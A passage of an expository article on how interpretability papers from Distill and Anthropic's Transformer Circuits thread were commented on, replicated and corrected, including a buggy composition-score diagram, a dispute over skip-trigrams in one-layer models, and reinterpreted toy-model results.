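| Nakkiran | Accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs | Reinterpretation |
| Goh on leakage | Accepted it for random targets and changed an equation | Minor erratum |
| Goh on linear features | Accepted the flaw in the definition and added a remark | Reinterpretation |
| Wallace | Welcomed the experiments but rejected copying as a rival explanation | Extension |
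| Gilmer and Hendrycks | Agreed on the need to study wider robustness | Extension |
| Nakano | Agreed and added experiments | Extension |

The authors did not withdraw any of their experimental results. They described the most important changes as clarifications of what they had not meant to claim. Besides the point about bugs, they denied claiming that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. A dataset can contain useful non-robust features that only some kinds of network can learn.

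"Clarification" is a slightly generous description. Before the discussion, Ilyas and colleagues had called adversarial vulnerability a "purely human-centric phenomenon" and had written that adversarial examples "arise from" non-robust features. In the conference version, they dropped "purely" and changed "arise from" to "can arise from", which turned a general explanation into a partial one. The first version supported the reading that Nakkiran argued against, whether or not they had intended it.

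### Whether readers of the paper can find the discussion

The authors had promised in their replies to update the paper, and they quickly posted a revised version on 12 August 2019 on arXiv, the preprint server where it had first appeared. The revision cites the discussion in its footnotes, main text and acknowledgements. The NeurIPS version also cites it, with web addresses in the reference list. A footnote on the second page refers readers to Nakkiran's comment for other possible causes of adversarial vulnerability, and later passages cite both of Goh's comments.

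Anyone who reads the full paper therefore has a good chance of finding the main objections, unlike people who read only the summary. The conference's web page for the paper by Ilyas and colleagues has the abstract but no link to the discussion. The paper still has its May title, and its abstract still claims that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features. People who had downloaded the first version would also have had to learn about the discussion elsewhere.

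Every comment links to the main discussion page and has the authors' reply beneath it. In the collected replies, the response to Nakkiran still has the placeholder "LINK" as the web address for the appendix with the 43.7% and 16.2% figures. The copy under Nakkiran's comment doesn't have this problem.

### Later research on bugs and features

Later researchers generally kept the finding that faint patterns can be useful and tried to work out what those patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the features behind adversarial examples are more than overfitted noise. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. This suggests that at least some of the patterns are not completely invisible to people.

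*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (February 2021) proposes that non-robust features often respond to small patterns within larger ones that people recognise. An attacker could then change the small part that the network depends on and leave the rest looking normal. This would make non-robust features less alien than the 2019 paper implied, since they would belong to the same visible objects as the robust ones.

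The question was still open in August 2025, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposed a different cause. Features in superposition overlap, so many tiny changes to an image could add up and activate a feature that isn't there. This explanation doesn't clearly support either side of the 2019 argument. The overlap would be a weakness in how the network stores information, which sounds like a bug, but the overlapping features could all be useful.

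## Comments and replications attached to Transformer Circuits papers

Olah's team at Anthropic kept a version of Distill's discussion format in the "Comments & Replications" sections of several early Transformer Circuits papers. The fullest example is under *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). It has ten comments, including several independent replications and a note by two of the paper's authors qualifying one of its most surprising results.

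### Who writes the comments

Authors choose many of the commenters on their own papers. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) explained in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that they had invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. The comments on *Toy Models* have the same introduction. At Distill, by contrast, Olah had edited a discussion of somebody else's paper. Researchers who have followed a project from its early stages know it well, but they are probably more sympathetic than the average reader. The introduction doesn't explain how anyone else could submit a comment.

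Authors also use the section for their own updates. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, put the correction to their faulty diagram there.

Each comment has a heading and usually a sentence about the writer, but no date, so readers have to work out the order from clues. Under *Toy Models*, Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute mentions seeing preliminary results, so his comment probably dates from around publication. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, refers to a follow-up paper that came out in January 2023.

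The missing dates matter because a comment on a draft may already have changed the paper. The *Toy Models* team's acknowledgements credited two commenters, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and Tom McGrath of DeepMind, with clarifying ideas, some of which the text doesn't capture. Readers can't easily tell whether the paper already addresses an objection at the foot of the page.

### Which toy model results outsiders repeated

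The toy model is a network so small that researchers can choose its features themselves. Each input x is a list of n features, most of which are zero at any given time. The model squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If features are rarely active, the model learns to store more than m of them, because two overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

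| Part of the paper | Commenters who reported matching results |
| --- | --- |
| Basic demonstration of superposition | Sachan; McGrath; Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI; Becker-Kahn; Hobbhahn |
| Sudden switches into superposition as conditions change | Sachan; McGrath |
| Geometric arrangement of features | Sachan; Wu and Mossing; Becker-Kahn |
| Abrupt jumps during training | Wu and Mossing; Becker-Kahn |
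| Superposition in individual neurons | Hobbhahn |

According to Anthropic's team, Wu and Mossing wrote their own code instead of running Anthropic's. The team told them that their replication made a bug in Anthropic's software a less likely explanation for the surprising results. A bug was a reasonable worry after the faulty diagram in the 2021 paper.

No commenter on *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions repeating the experiment in which a model computes absolute values in superposition, or the work linking superposition to adversarial examples. The comments also don't include every replication. They omit *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), published on the personal site of a reader who set out in spring 2024 to reproduce every plot in the paper.

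### New solutions and a disagreement about cost

For a model with two features and one dimension, the authors had calculated the loss, or average error, of particular settings of the weights. McGrath derived the loss for every setting, leaving out the biases, and found that the best solution sometimes gives both features nearly the same weight, about 1/√2. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

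With equal weights, the model outputs the average of the two features for each of them. If both features are always active, with random values between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for weights of 1 and −1. If only one is ever active at a time, weights of 1 and −1 make no error, while equal weights recover only half the active feature's value. But a model with biases can also reach 1/12 when both features are always active, by storing one and outputting 0.5 for the other, so McGrath's equal-weight solution may matter less in the full model.

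Sachan reported that the diagrams of when superposition appears looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Some functions seemed to make neurons mix more features than others. Redwood's full study came out later, and an undated update beneath Sachan's comment points to it.

The sharpest disagreement with *Toy Models* comes from Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer. Schiefer was also an author of the paper. The paper predicts that removing superposition would greatly reduce performance. The three commenters found a training method that gave each neuron in their toy models a single feature, and suggested that "at least in some limits" this may not reduce performance at all. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the paper's prediction was for a fixed number of neurons, while one of the commenters' designs supplied many more. The paper's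 authors answered only the first three comments on the page, so they left no reply explaining this.

Two other comments affected the team's later work and assumptions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data and recovered features almost identical to the ones they had put in, but their results on a small language model were inconclusive. By May 2023, Anthropic's team was concentrating on this general approach, and in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) it thanked Sharkey's group for helpful comments.

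Neel Nanda wrote about a possible counterexample to the idea that networks represent features as directions. Researchers had trained a transformer on the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its activations with a small neural network, but not with a linear method. Olah argued that the model might be using different features, which would be linear. Nanda found these features, which represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear method looking for "black" had failed because black and white take turns being the player about to move. Olah made his prediction when the evidence pointed the other way, so the result supports the idea better than an example chosen to fit it would.

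### Feature pressure and the tidy shapes

The *Toy Models* team had found that features in superposition often arrange themselves into regular shapes. With two dimensions and sparse features, for example, five features can spread out as a pentagon. To measure how much room each feature gets, the authors defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other feature has a dimensionality of 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and five features arranged in a pentagon have 2/5 each.

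"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that the dimensionalities of features, meaning the fraction of a dimension each one gets, add up to the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained why in a comment. The dimensionalities of evenly spread features nearly match their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row contributes to a matrix, which always add up to the matrix's rank.

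The original paper linked the choice of shape to sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active. Tom Henighan and Olah later added a comment reporting that the shapes also depend on "feature pressure", the ratio of the features a model would ideally represent to the dimensions it has for them. Higher feature pressure often produced cleaner shapes, especially when features were very sparse, and so did longer training. In some cases the clean shapes didn't appear without these changes.

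They couldn't explain why features that the model leaves out should affect the arrangement of the rest, but suggested that the omitted features add noise or that the model still represents them very faintly. The double descent paper has a possible clue. Henighan and colleagues gave a two-dimensional model 10,000 features, and with enough data it arranged five of them in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. But they found that the five had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5, which they attributed to the combined effect of the other 9,995 features.

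The comment doesn't affect the main result of *Toy Models*, since a model can use superposition without forming regular shapes. It mildly reinterprets the geometry. The plots are still valid, but sparsity only partly explains them. Finding no regular shapes in a small or briefly trained model therefore doesn't show that superposition is absent. The pressure is probably high in large language models, which might favour regular shapes, but Henighan and Olah had investigated only briefly and gave no threshold. *Toy Models* had already warned that its geometric results were among the least certain to carry over to real networks.

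The comment is undated, but the team called it "recent" on 24 May 2023, just over eight months after publication, so the correction took no longer than that.

### Comments on induction heads and double descent

Two outside researchers commented on *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022). An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A.

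Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how well this description fits two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised ones and compared the change in loss with the effect of removing the head. For the head that attends to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, the idealised version recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head itself, the simple rule recovered about 65%, and adding a rule for longer repeated sequences recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

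Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in two public model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Lieberum also questioned the paper's speculation about the minimum length of text a model needs for induction heads to form. On artificial data, four tokens were enough, which suggests that the minimum depends more on the data than on the model. The authors didn't reply to either comment. The page also has a change log for edits made after publication.

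Jermyn replicated the double descent paper, which studied toy models trained on limited data, and found the same broad pattern with very different numbers. Jermyn's models started learning general features at about 20,000 training examples, compared with 5,000 in the paper. In the middle range between memorising and generalising, their error on new data reached 5,000, while the paper reported about 1.01. The authors suspected a difference in training settings but didn't pursue it, because they cared only that the transition existed. A gap that large was a reason to examine the middle range more closely, and the team reinterpreted that range in July 2023.

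Olah and Henighan added a smaller qualification under the heading "Optimization Failures in 2D". In their two-dimensional models, memorised data points usually formed a regular polygon on one circle, but occasionally they settled on two circles of different sizes that never merged. They thought this "two circle" pattern was probably a quirk of training in two dimensions, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

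### The New Comments Digest

Readers who finished a paper on publication day had no reason to check the bottom of the page for new comments months later. In its May 2023 update, the team acknowledged that comments submitted well after publication "might not be seen" and added a "New Comments Digest" with headings for four papers: *A Mathematical Framework*, *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, *Toy Models* and the double descent paper. In short notes elsewhere in the update, Henighan and Olah repeated their findings on feature pressure and the two circles.

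This was a good fix because it told people who had already read the papers about the new comments. However, the next update in the series, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), has no digest, and the one-line descriptions of later updates in Anthropic's feed don't mention one. The digest looks like a one-off, but it could have returned in a later update, because some of those descriptions mention only a collection of small items.

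### Outside responses in 2025 and 2026

More recent replications and commentary have appeared on other sites rather than at the foot of the papers. In 2025 the team published papers on circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organisations, later put replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models. Goodfire published another replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, on its own website. Joint work of this kind can be more thorough than a comment, but readers of the original papers may not know to look for it.

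Invited commentary resumed in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. The paper compares some of Claude's internal representations to the "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic again chose the commenters, but this time published their responses as a separate PDF.

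The PDF records changes to a draft better than the old comments did. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache date their exchanges with the team to late May and early June 2026, and italicize the passages about findings that came after their first draft. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows objections alongside the team's responses. For example, the two objected that a capacity of about 25 concepts seemed high compared with human working memory. In the italic passage beneath, they add that later analyses found only about six coherent ideas, since several of the concepts can belong to one idea.

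Nanda's commentary includes a replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. One test used questions with a hidden middle step, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model works out "France" first, replacing "France" in its middle layers should change the answer more effectively than replacing "Paris" there. Anthropic's team found this in Claude, and Nanda was persuaded. But on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two replacements worked about equally well, so the evidence for a separate middle step is weaker there.

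## A corrected diagram and a disputed claim in the 2021 transformer framework paper

Two problems with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* came to light in early 2023. A software bug had spoiled one diagram, and a critic pointed out that a central claim about the simplest transformers was false if taken literally. The authors added a correction for the diagram to the page. Olah promised to clarify the claim, but the page still has no clarification.

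### How attention heads combine

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They had made little progress with MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and left them out. GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers.

An attention head selects which tokens to attend to and copies information from them to the current position. To select tokens, it computes a *query* from the current token and a *key* from each token so far, and gives a high score to tokens whose keys match the query. It then computes a *value* from each token and adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

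The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the residual stream into queries, keys and values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, writes the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues merged the four into two. W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines which tokens a head attends to, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from them.

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that the first-layer heads have already written to. A first-layer head can therefore affect the query, key or value of a second-layer head, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Without them, a two-layer model is equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

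Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, rely on K-composition. Suppose "Lovelace" came after "Ada" early in a text, and "Ada" has just appeared again. A first-layer head has already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that the previous token was "Ada". The induction head's query matches that record in the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

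The authors measured how strongly each pair of heads composed. For K-composition, the score was

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The double bars stand for the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys ignore everything the earlier head writes. The authors then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes.

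In the paper's diagram of a two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, and all of it came from a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. A bug had made this result cleaner than it should have been.

### The shortcut that gave the wrong norm

In the team's models, the residual stream typically had 768 dimensions and each head worked with 64. The product W_QK W_OV is then a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, even though it is built from smaller matrices that each have one side of length 64. The team wrote a software library that stored such products as separate factors and looked for faster ways to calculate with them.

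One cheap method is to move a matrix from one end of a product to the other, which can shrink the result to 64 × 64. It works for the *trace*, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It also works for the nonzero *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. The library used the same trick for the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't work. Two small matrices are enough to show this:

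A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

AB = [[0, 0], [0, 0]], so its trace is 0 and ‖AB‖ = 0

BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], so its trace is 0 and ‖BA‖ = 1

The eigenvalues of both products are all zero too, so testing the shortcut on traces and eigenvalues would not have revealed the error. If B is the earlier head and A the later one, B writes only to the first dimension and A reads only from the second, so they don't compose and the correct score is 0. Reversing the order gives 1, the highest possible score.

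The library could have computed the right answer just as fast. The squared norm of AB equals the trace of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), and if AB passes through a 64-wide channel, AᵀA and BBᵀ are both only 64 × 64.

The actual calculation had four matrices instead of two. For K-composition, the team meant to take the norm of W_QᵀW_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The library instead used either W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or W_V W_QᵀW_K W_O. Both put W_V directly before W_Qᵀ, and the product of those two matrices is large when the earlier head's values and the later head's queries draw on the same part of the residual stream.

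The faulty score was therefore high only when the later head used the earlier head's output in its key and its query depended on the same kind of information that the earlier head copied. An induction head and its previous-token head meet both conditions, because the previous-token head copies a token's identity and the induction head searches for a token's identity. Many other pairs meet only the first condition, so the diagram showed little of their composition.

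Olah writes in his correction note that the library had "implicitly computed something quite interesting". That's fair, since the accidental measure detects induction heads quite well. But the paper had presented it as a measure of composition in general and used the absence of other lines in the diagram as evidence.

The formula printed under the diagram was always correct, so anyone who wrote their own code from it would have avoided the bug. This matters because researchers still use the score. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) discusses it as an established way to compare heads in different layers from their weights alone.

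### What the corrected diagram changes

The previous-token head is as important in the corrected scores as it was before, but the scores also show some composition that was missing from the first diagram. Mainly, two of the induction heads also use a second first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens instead of just the previous one.

This makes sense for an induction head. If it can match only one token, it will give equal weight to every earlier "the" when it reaches another "the". With information about several preceding tokens, it can match a longer phrase. Elhage and colleagues had already described such heads in other two-layer models, so the correction made their main example more like those.

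Olah wrote that the bug affected only one diagram but changed the interpretation of the section on two-layer models "in some ways". He didn't list the affected sentences, and the main text still has its original wording, so readers have to work out which statements depended on the faulty scores.

| Statement in the main text | Standing after the correction |
| --- | --- |
| The only significant composition is K-composition with one first-layer head | Wrong about there being only one head |
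| Most heads take no part in composition and act roughly like skip-trigrams | Possibly still true of most heads, but more of them compose than it seemed |
| V-composition matters little in this model | Supported by a separate experiment |
| There is no significant Q-composition | Dependent on the scores, so readers need the corrected diagram |
| Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it | Supported by tests that did not use the norm |

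The separate experiment on V-composition removed its contribution directly. It recorded each head's attention pattern, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and blocked any information that had to pass through two heads in turn. Predictions got only slightly worse. Because the patterns were fixed, the experiment couldn't detect Q- or K-composition, which work by changing them. The statement about Q-composition has no similar support, and Olah's note doesn't mention whether the corrected scores show any Q-composition.

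The tests of induction heads are more reliable. In one, the model received a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads looked back to the right places even though normal language statistics were no help. Another test used eigenvalues, so reordering the matrices does not undermine it.

The bug does weaken one defence of the eigenvalue test. The authors had considered whether their reasoning was circular, since they chose the heads by their composition scores and then ran the test on partly the same product of matrices. They answered that a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, yet the test found mostly positive ones. A high score still doesn't imply them, because the score is based on norms, which don't depend on sign. But the faulty score favoured induction heads in particular, so the authors had selected the heads less neutrally than they thought.

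### The correction on the page and its date

A reader who sees the diagram will almost certainly see the correction box above it first. But the faulty diagram is still in the main text and the corrected one is in the comments, so a reader who stops at the box learns that the diagram is wrong but not what is missing from it.

The longer note gives the cause of the error, the formulas for the intended and actual calculations, and both versions of the plot. It is much better than the erratum for Goh's momentum article, where readers can't tell which equation changed. The note's main omissions are a date and a list of the affected sentences. One such sentence, in the caption directly beneath the diagram, still mentions significant composition with "only one layer 0 head" (layers are numbered from zero).

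The correction note on the page is undated. Olah mentioned the bug on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in a discussion that began on 17 February 2023, and his comment was up by 16 March. He described the correction as one of several he was planning to make to past papers, so the note must be later than the comment.

The correction probably appeared by 24 May 2023, when the team's New Comments Digest included a heading for *A Mathematical Framework*. The comments under that heading probably included the correction, though Olah's February summary of follow-up research could also explain the heading. Based on these dates, the correction lag was about 14 to 17 months, but it could have been longer if the digest didn't include the correction.

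Olah's comment on LessWrong was blunter than the erratum. He wrote that "we misunderstood the induction heads we were studying", and that the bug was in a library he had written. He also explained that the team had chosen this model because it seemed to be the simplest example of composition they could find. The bug had therefore affected their choice of model as well as how they drew it, though the erratum doesn't mention the effect on their choice.

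Olah disclosed all this while defending the paper against a different criticism. Outside researchers had been testing how well the standard description of induction heads fits real models. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, for instance, starts from a naive hypothesis about a two-layer attention-only model and refines it. Olah was tired of hearing such refinements used as evidence against the framework. He argued that his team had always expected induction heads to match longer sequences, and mentioned the bug to explain why their own example had looked so simple.

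The team apparently found the bug itself, since nobody outside it is credited. Outsiders would have had difficulty finding it because the authors list one of their research libraries, a tool for interactive visualisations, as released, but not the one with the bug.

### The claim about one-layer models

The second problem concerns an even simpler model, one with a single layer. Such a model has no composition, so Elhage and colleagues could write its output as a sum of separate terms. One term depends only on the current token, so it can capture only *bigrams*, pairs of neighbouring tokens such as "Barack" and "Obama".

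Each attention head adds a term built from two tables. The first scores how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token. The second gives the effect of each earlier token, once the head attends to it, on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. The authors searched for large values and found skip-trigrams such as "Israel", then "K", then "nes", which makes sense only if you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

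"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concluded that people can understand a one-layer model as a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models. Each attention head has one table for which tokens to attend to and another for what to predict, and people can find the skip-trigrams by reading these tables. Because the tables are separate, a head can't adjust all three tokens together. If a single head makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" likelier.

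So a head can't store just any list of skip-trigrams. The critic objected that a head can also do things no such list can, because of how it turns scores into attention.

### How tokens compete for attention

A head converts its scores into weights with a function called *softmax*. If token i has score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The denominator sums over every token the head could attend to, so the weights always add up to 1. A new token with a high score lowers the weights of all the others.

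Suppose a head at the word "in" gives "keep" a score of 2, and treat the rest of the text as one filler token with a score of 0. The weight on "keep" is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If the word "born" is added with a score of 4, the weight on "keep" falls to e² / (e² + 1 + e⁴), or 0.12, although neither "keep" nor "in" has changed.

The effect on the prediction is just as large. Suppose full attention to "keep" would raise the score for "mind" by 5, and neither "born" nor the filler affects it.

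| Earlier words, besides filler | Weight on "keep" | Increase in the score for "mind" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 |
| "keep" | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| "born" | – | 0 |
| "keep" and "born" | 0.12 | 0.6 |

No plain list of skip-trigrams can fit all four rows, because each earlier word in such a list makes a fixed contribution and the contributions add up. The second and third rows would therefore make the fourth 4.4. An entry in which "born" lowers the score for "mind" by 3.8 would correct the fourth row but make the third wrong, since "born" appears there without "keep" and has no effect.

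Repetition causes a similar mismatch. If "keep" appears twice, a list counts its contribution twice and gives an increase of 8.8. In the actual head, the two copies have a combined weight of 0.94, so the increase is only 4.7.

A head could make use of this competition. The authors had noticed that when nothing relevant is present, heads often attend to certain tokens and copy very little from them. If some other token also has a high score and little to copy, its presence effectively switches the head off. That token's row in the second table would look empty, so a person searching for large skip-trigrams would overlook it even though it controls what the head does.

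The critic made both parts of this argument in a LessWrong post, which included a small artificial task that a one-layer model can perform perfectly but an additive list of skip-trigrams can't. The critic also argued that people can't interpret the tables without knowing which tokens tend to occur together. In the example above, the entry for "keep" matters a great deal if "born" is rare in such texts but hardly at all if it is common.

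### Olah's reply

Olah agreed with the critic's example but preferred to describe the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared them to proteins, which differ in how strongly they bind to other molecules. A protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one, but biologists can still say that the weaker protein has a binding strength. He thought skip-trigrams were similarly still a reasonable unit for describing a one-layer model, if people remember that they compete.

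This is a good defence of the tables, because together with the bigram term and the softmax rule they contain everything needed to calculate the simplified model's predictions. It's a weaker defence of reading the tables one entry at a time. A large skip-trigram entry predicts the model's output only if one knows what else contributes to it, just as a binding strength predicts what a protein will do only if one knows what else is in the solution.

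Olah also suspected a misunderstanding about the paper's reference to independent skip-trigram models. He explained that "independent" described the models, one for each head, and not the skip-trigrams inside them. The heads are independent in this sense because each has its own softmax and they add their outputs together. The point needed making in 2021 because the usual equations for transformers obscure this independence by joining the heads' outputs into one long list.

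### Mathematics or wording

Olah didn't dispute that a one-layer model can do things that an additive list of skip-trigrams can't. The paper had even mentioned the cause in a footnote, which explained that attention to one token technically depends on all the others. The paper also included a correct, narrower version of the claim. If one records a model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, its output becomes a linear function of the tokens and their contributions do add up, but the patterns change with each new text.

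The critic's view that the paper claimed more than this seems the more natural reading. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that one-layer models "can be understood as" a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams, which might mean only that the description is helpful. But it then says that the section will "rigorously show this correspondence", and its opening summary uses the verb "are", so a reader could reasonably take this as a mathematical result.

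Olah, who led the project, replied that he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but "hadn't realized it could give rise to this behavior". His reply suggests that the problem was not just the wording, since the critic had found a consequence of the framework that he had missed.

The critic and Olah still disagreed about what it means to understand a network. The critic wanted to know what each number in the model does without checking all the others. Since the tables don't allow this, the critic thought researchers should always study a model's weights together with the kind of text it processes. Olah agreed that such text is useful but worried about relying on it, because he wanted to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training, where an explanation that works only for familiar text may fail.

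He had seen this happen early in his time at Anthropic, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared at once, but they did not hold when he returned to ordinary training text, because the parts of the model that seemed to do arithmetic were often mainly doing other things. He therefore preferred a general account of the mechanism, which people could apply to a particular kind of text by working out which tokens will occur together and block each other.

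These positions are closer than they look, because both sides would need the scores and the texts to predict what the head usually does. In the example with "keep" and "born", Olah's approach would be to start with the scores for both words and then check how often they occur together, while the critic would start with the texts. How often competition matters in trained models is also an empirical question, and neither side had good figures.

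### The missing clarification

Olah ended his first reply by promising to include this point among the clarifications he already planned to make to the team's papers, adding, "we'll link to your example!" The diagram correction, which was on the same list, did appear, but the clarification about skip-trigrams did not. The main text, comments and acknowledgements of Elhage and colleagues' paper don't mention the dispute, and there is no box or note beside the statements that prompted it.

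Olah's summary of follow-up research on the page could easily have mentioned the problem. It covers work up to February 2023, the month of the critic's post, and cites several outside studies of induction heads and attention. One sentence there would have been enough to warn readers. The only qualification on the page is the footnote about softmax, and people who don't already know about the problem are unlikely to see why the footnote matters.

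Some evidence suggests that the omission did harm. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that Anthropic's own team had made a mistake in a later toy model because it still thought of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams. Olah had publicly accepted the point by then, so a note on the old page might not have helped the team, but it would have helped newcomers who learned the framework from that page.

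### The July 2025 note on features

Olah returned to the paper in the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*. In *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, he explained that the team could not extract features from superposition in 2021, so they described many ideas through the eigenvalues of matrices. He wanted to restate these ideas more simply.

He used three related kinds of feature. If X is a feature that detects some property of a token, prev(X) detects that the previous token had the property, and say(X) makes the model produce an output with it. For the token "cat", these would stand for "this is 'cat'", "the last token was 'cat'" and "say 'cat' next". The main types of attention head then become short rules:

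| Head | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Copying head | Turns X into say(X) |
| Previous-token head | Turns X into prev(X) |
| Induction head | Looks for a token with prev(X) when the current token is X, then copies that token as a copying head would |

This is much easier to follow than the original, and it also explains why the team had used eigenvalues. In a table with a row for each say(X) and a column for each X, a copying head should have its large positive numbers along the diagonal, where "cat" meets "say 'cat'". A table like this has positive eigenvalues. In 2021 the team couldn't list the features, so they used the model's tokens as a rough substitute and checked the eigenvalues of that table. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model seemed to be copying.

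Copying produces positive eigenvalues, but they don't prove that copying is happening. For example, both eigenvalues of the table [[−1, 2], [−2, 3]] equal 1, yet the first token makes itself less likely. Elhage and colleagues warned about such cases in 2021 and treated the eigenvalues as strong evidence instead of proof. Olah's note gives the reason for the method but doesn't repeat the warning.

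The note doesn't mention the faulty norm, but there was little reason to, since the bug didn't affect the eigenvalue tests it discusses. However, the note's description of induction heads fits the corrected diagram better than the original. Olah wrote that besides matching the current token, an induction head can match the token before it, by looking for a place where the same token appeared two positions back. This requires information about more than one preceding token, which the second first-layer head in the corrected diagram could supply.

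The note doesn't address the dispute about skip-trigrams either, and restating the framework in terms of features doesn't resolve it. An induction head still scores each earlier position and passes the scores through softmax. If two positions match the current token, they share the head's attention, and a third position with a much higher score can take nearly all of it. The rules in the table describe what a head matches and what it copies, but predicting the head's output still requires knowing what else is in the text.

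Olah presented the note as a clearer explanation of old ideas, so it would usually count as an extension rather than a correction. It would be most useful to first-time readers of the 2021 paper, but that paper has no notice pointing to it.

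## The July 2023 update and two results it reinterpreted

On 18 July 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its explanations of two of its earlier findings about toy models, though the measurements were still valid. One finding, less than two months old, concerned attention heads that seemed to hold skip-trigrams in superposition. The other was a range of dataset sizes in which the team hadn't been able to work out what its models were doing.

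### Skip-trigrams that one head can't store

In the May 2023 update, Anthropic's team asked whether attention heads could also use superposition to hold more patterns than there are heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams, all beginning with the same token, appeared more often than by chance. For example, if [0] has appeared earlier, [4] is likely to follow [1], and [5] is likely to follow [2].

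The researchers called such a set *OV-incoherent*. A head's OV matrix copies the same information from [0] whether the current token is [1] or [2], so attending to [0] can't determine the choice between [4] and [5].

One head alone can't do this task perfectly. In a sequence of only [1]s, the head's output is exactly what it copies from [1], however it divides its attention. Because the sequence contains no [0], every next token should be equally likely, so what the head copies from [1] must not favour any token. The same is true of [2]. The whole prediction must therefore come from [0], which gives the same prediction in both cases.

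When the data contained more of these skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the researchers found that each skip-trigram was spread over at least two heads. They concluded that the models used superposition and warned against studying heads in isolation.

### The two-head solution

In May the team didn't know what algorithm the models had learned. Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah then studied a simpler model with two heads and worked out how it could solve the task. In the solution Anthropic published in July, head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as though [0] had appeared. If [0] has appeared, head 1 attends to it and copies nothing from it. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and subtracts whatever head 0 added.

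| Earlier [0]? | Present token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | [1] | Raises [4] | Nothing | Predicts [4] |
| Yes | [2] | Raises [5] | Nothing | Predicts [5] |
| No | [1] | Raises [4] | Lowers [4] equally | No preference |
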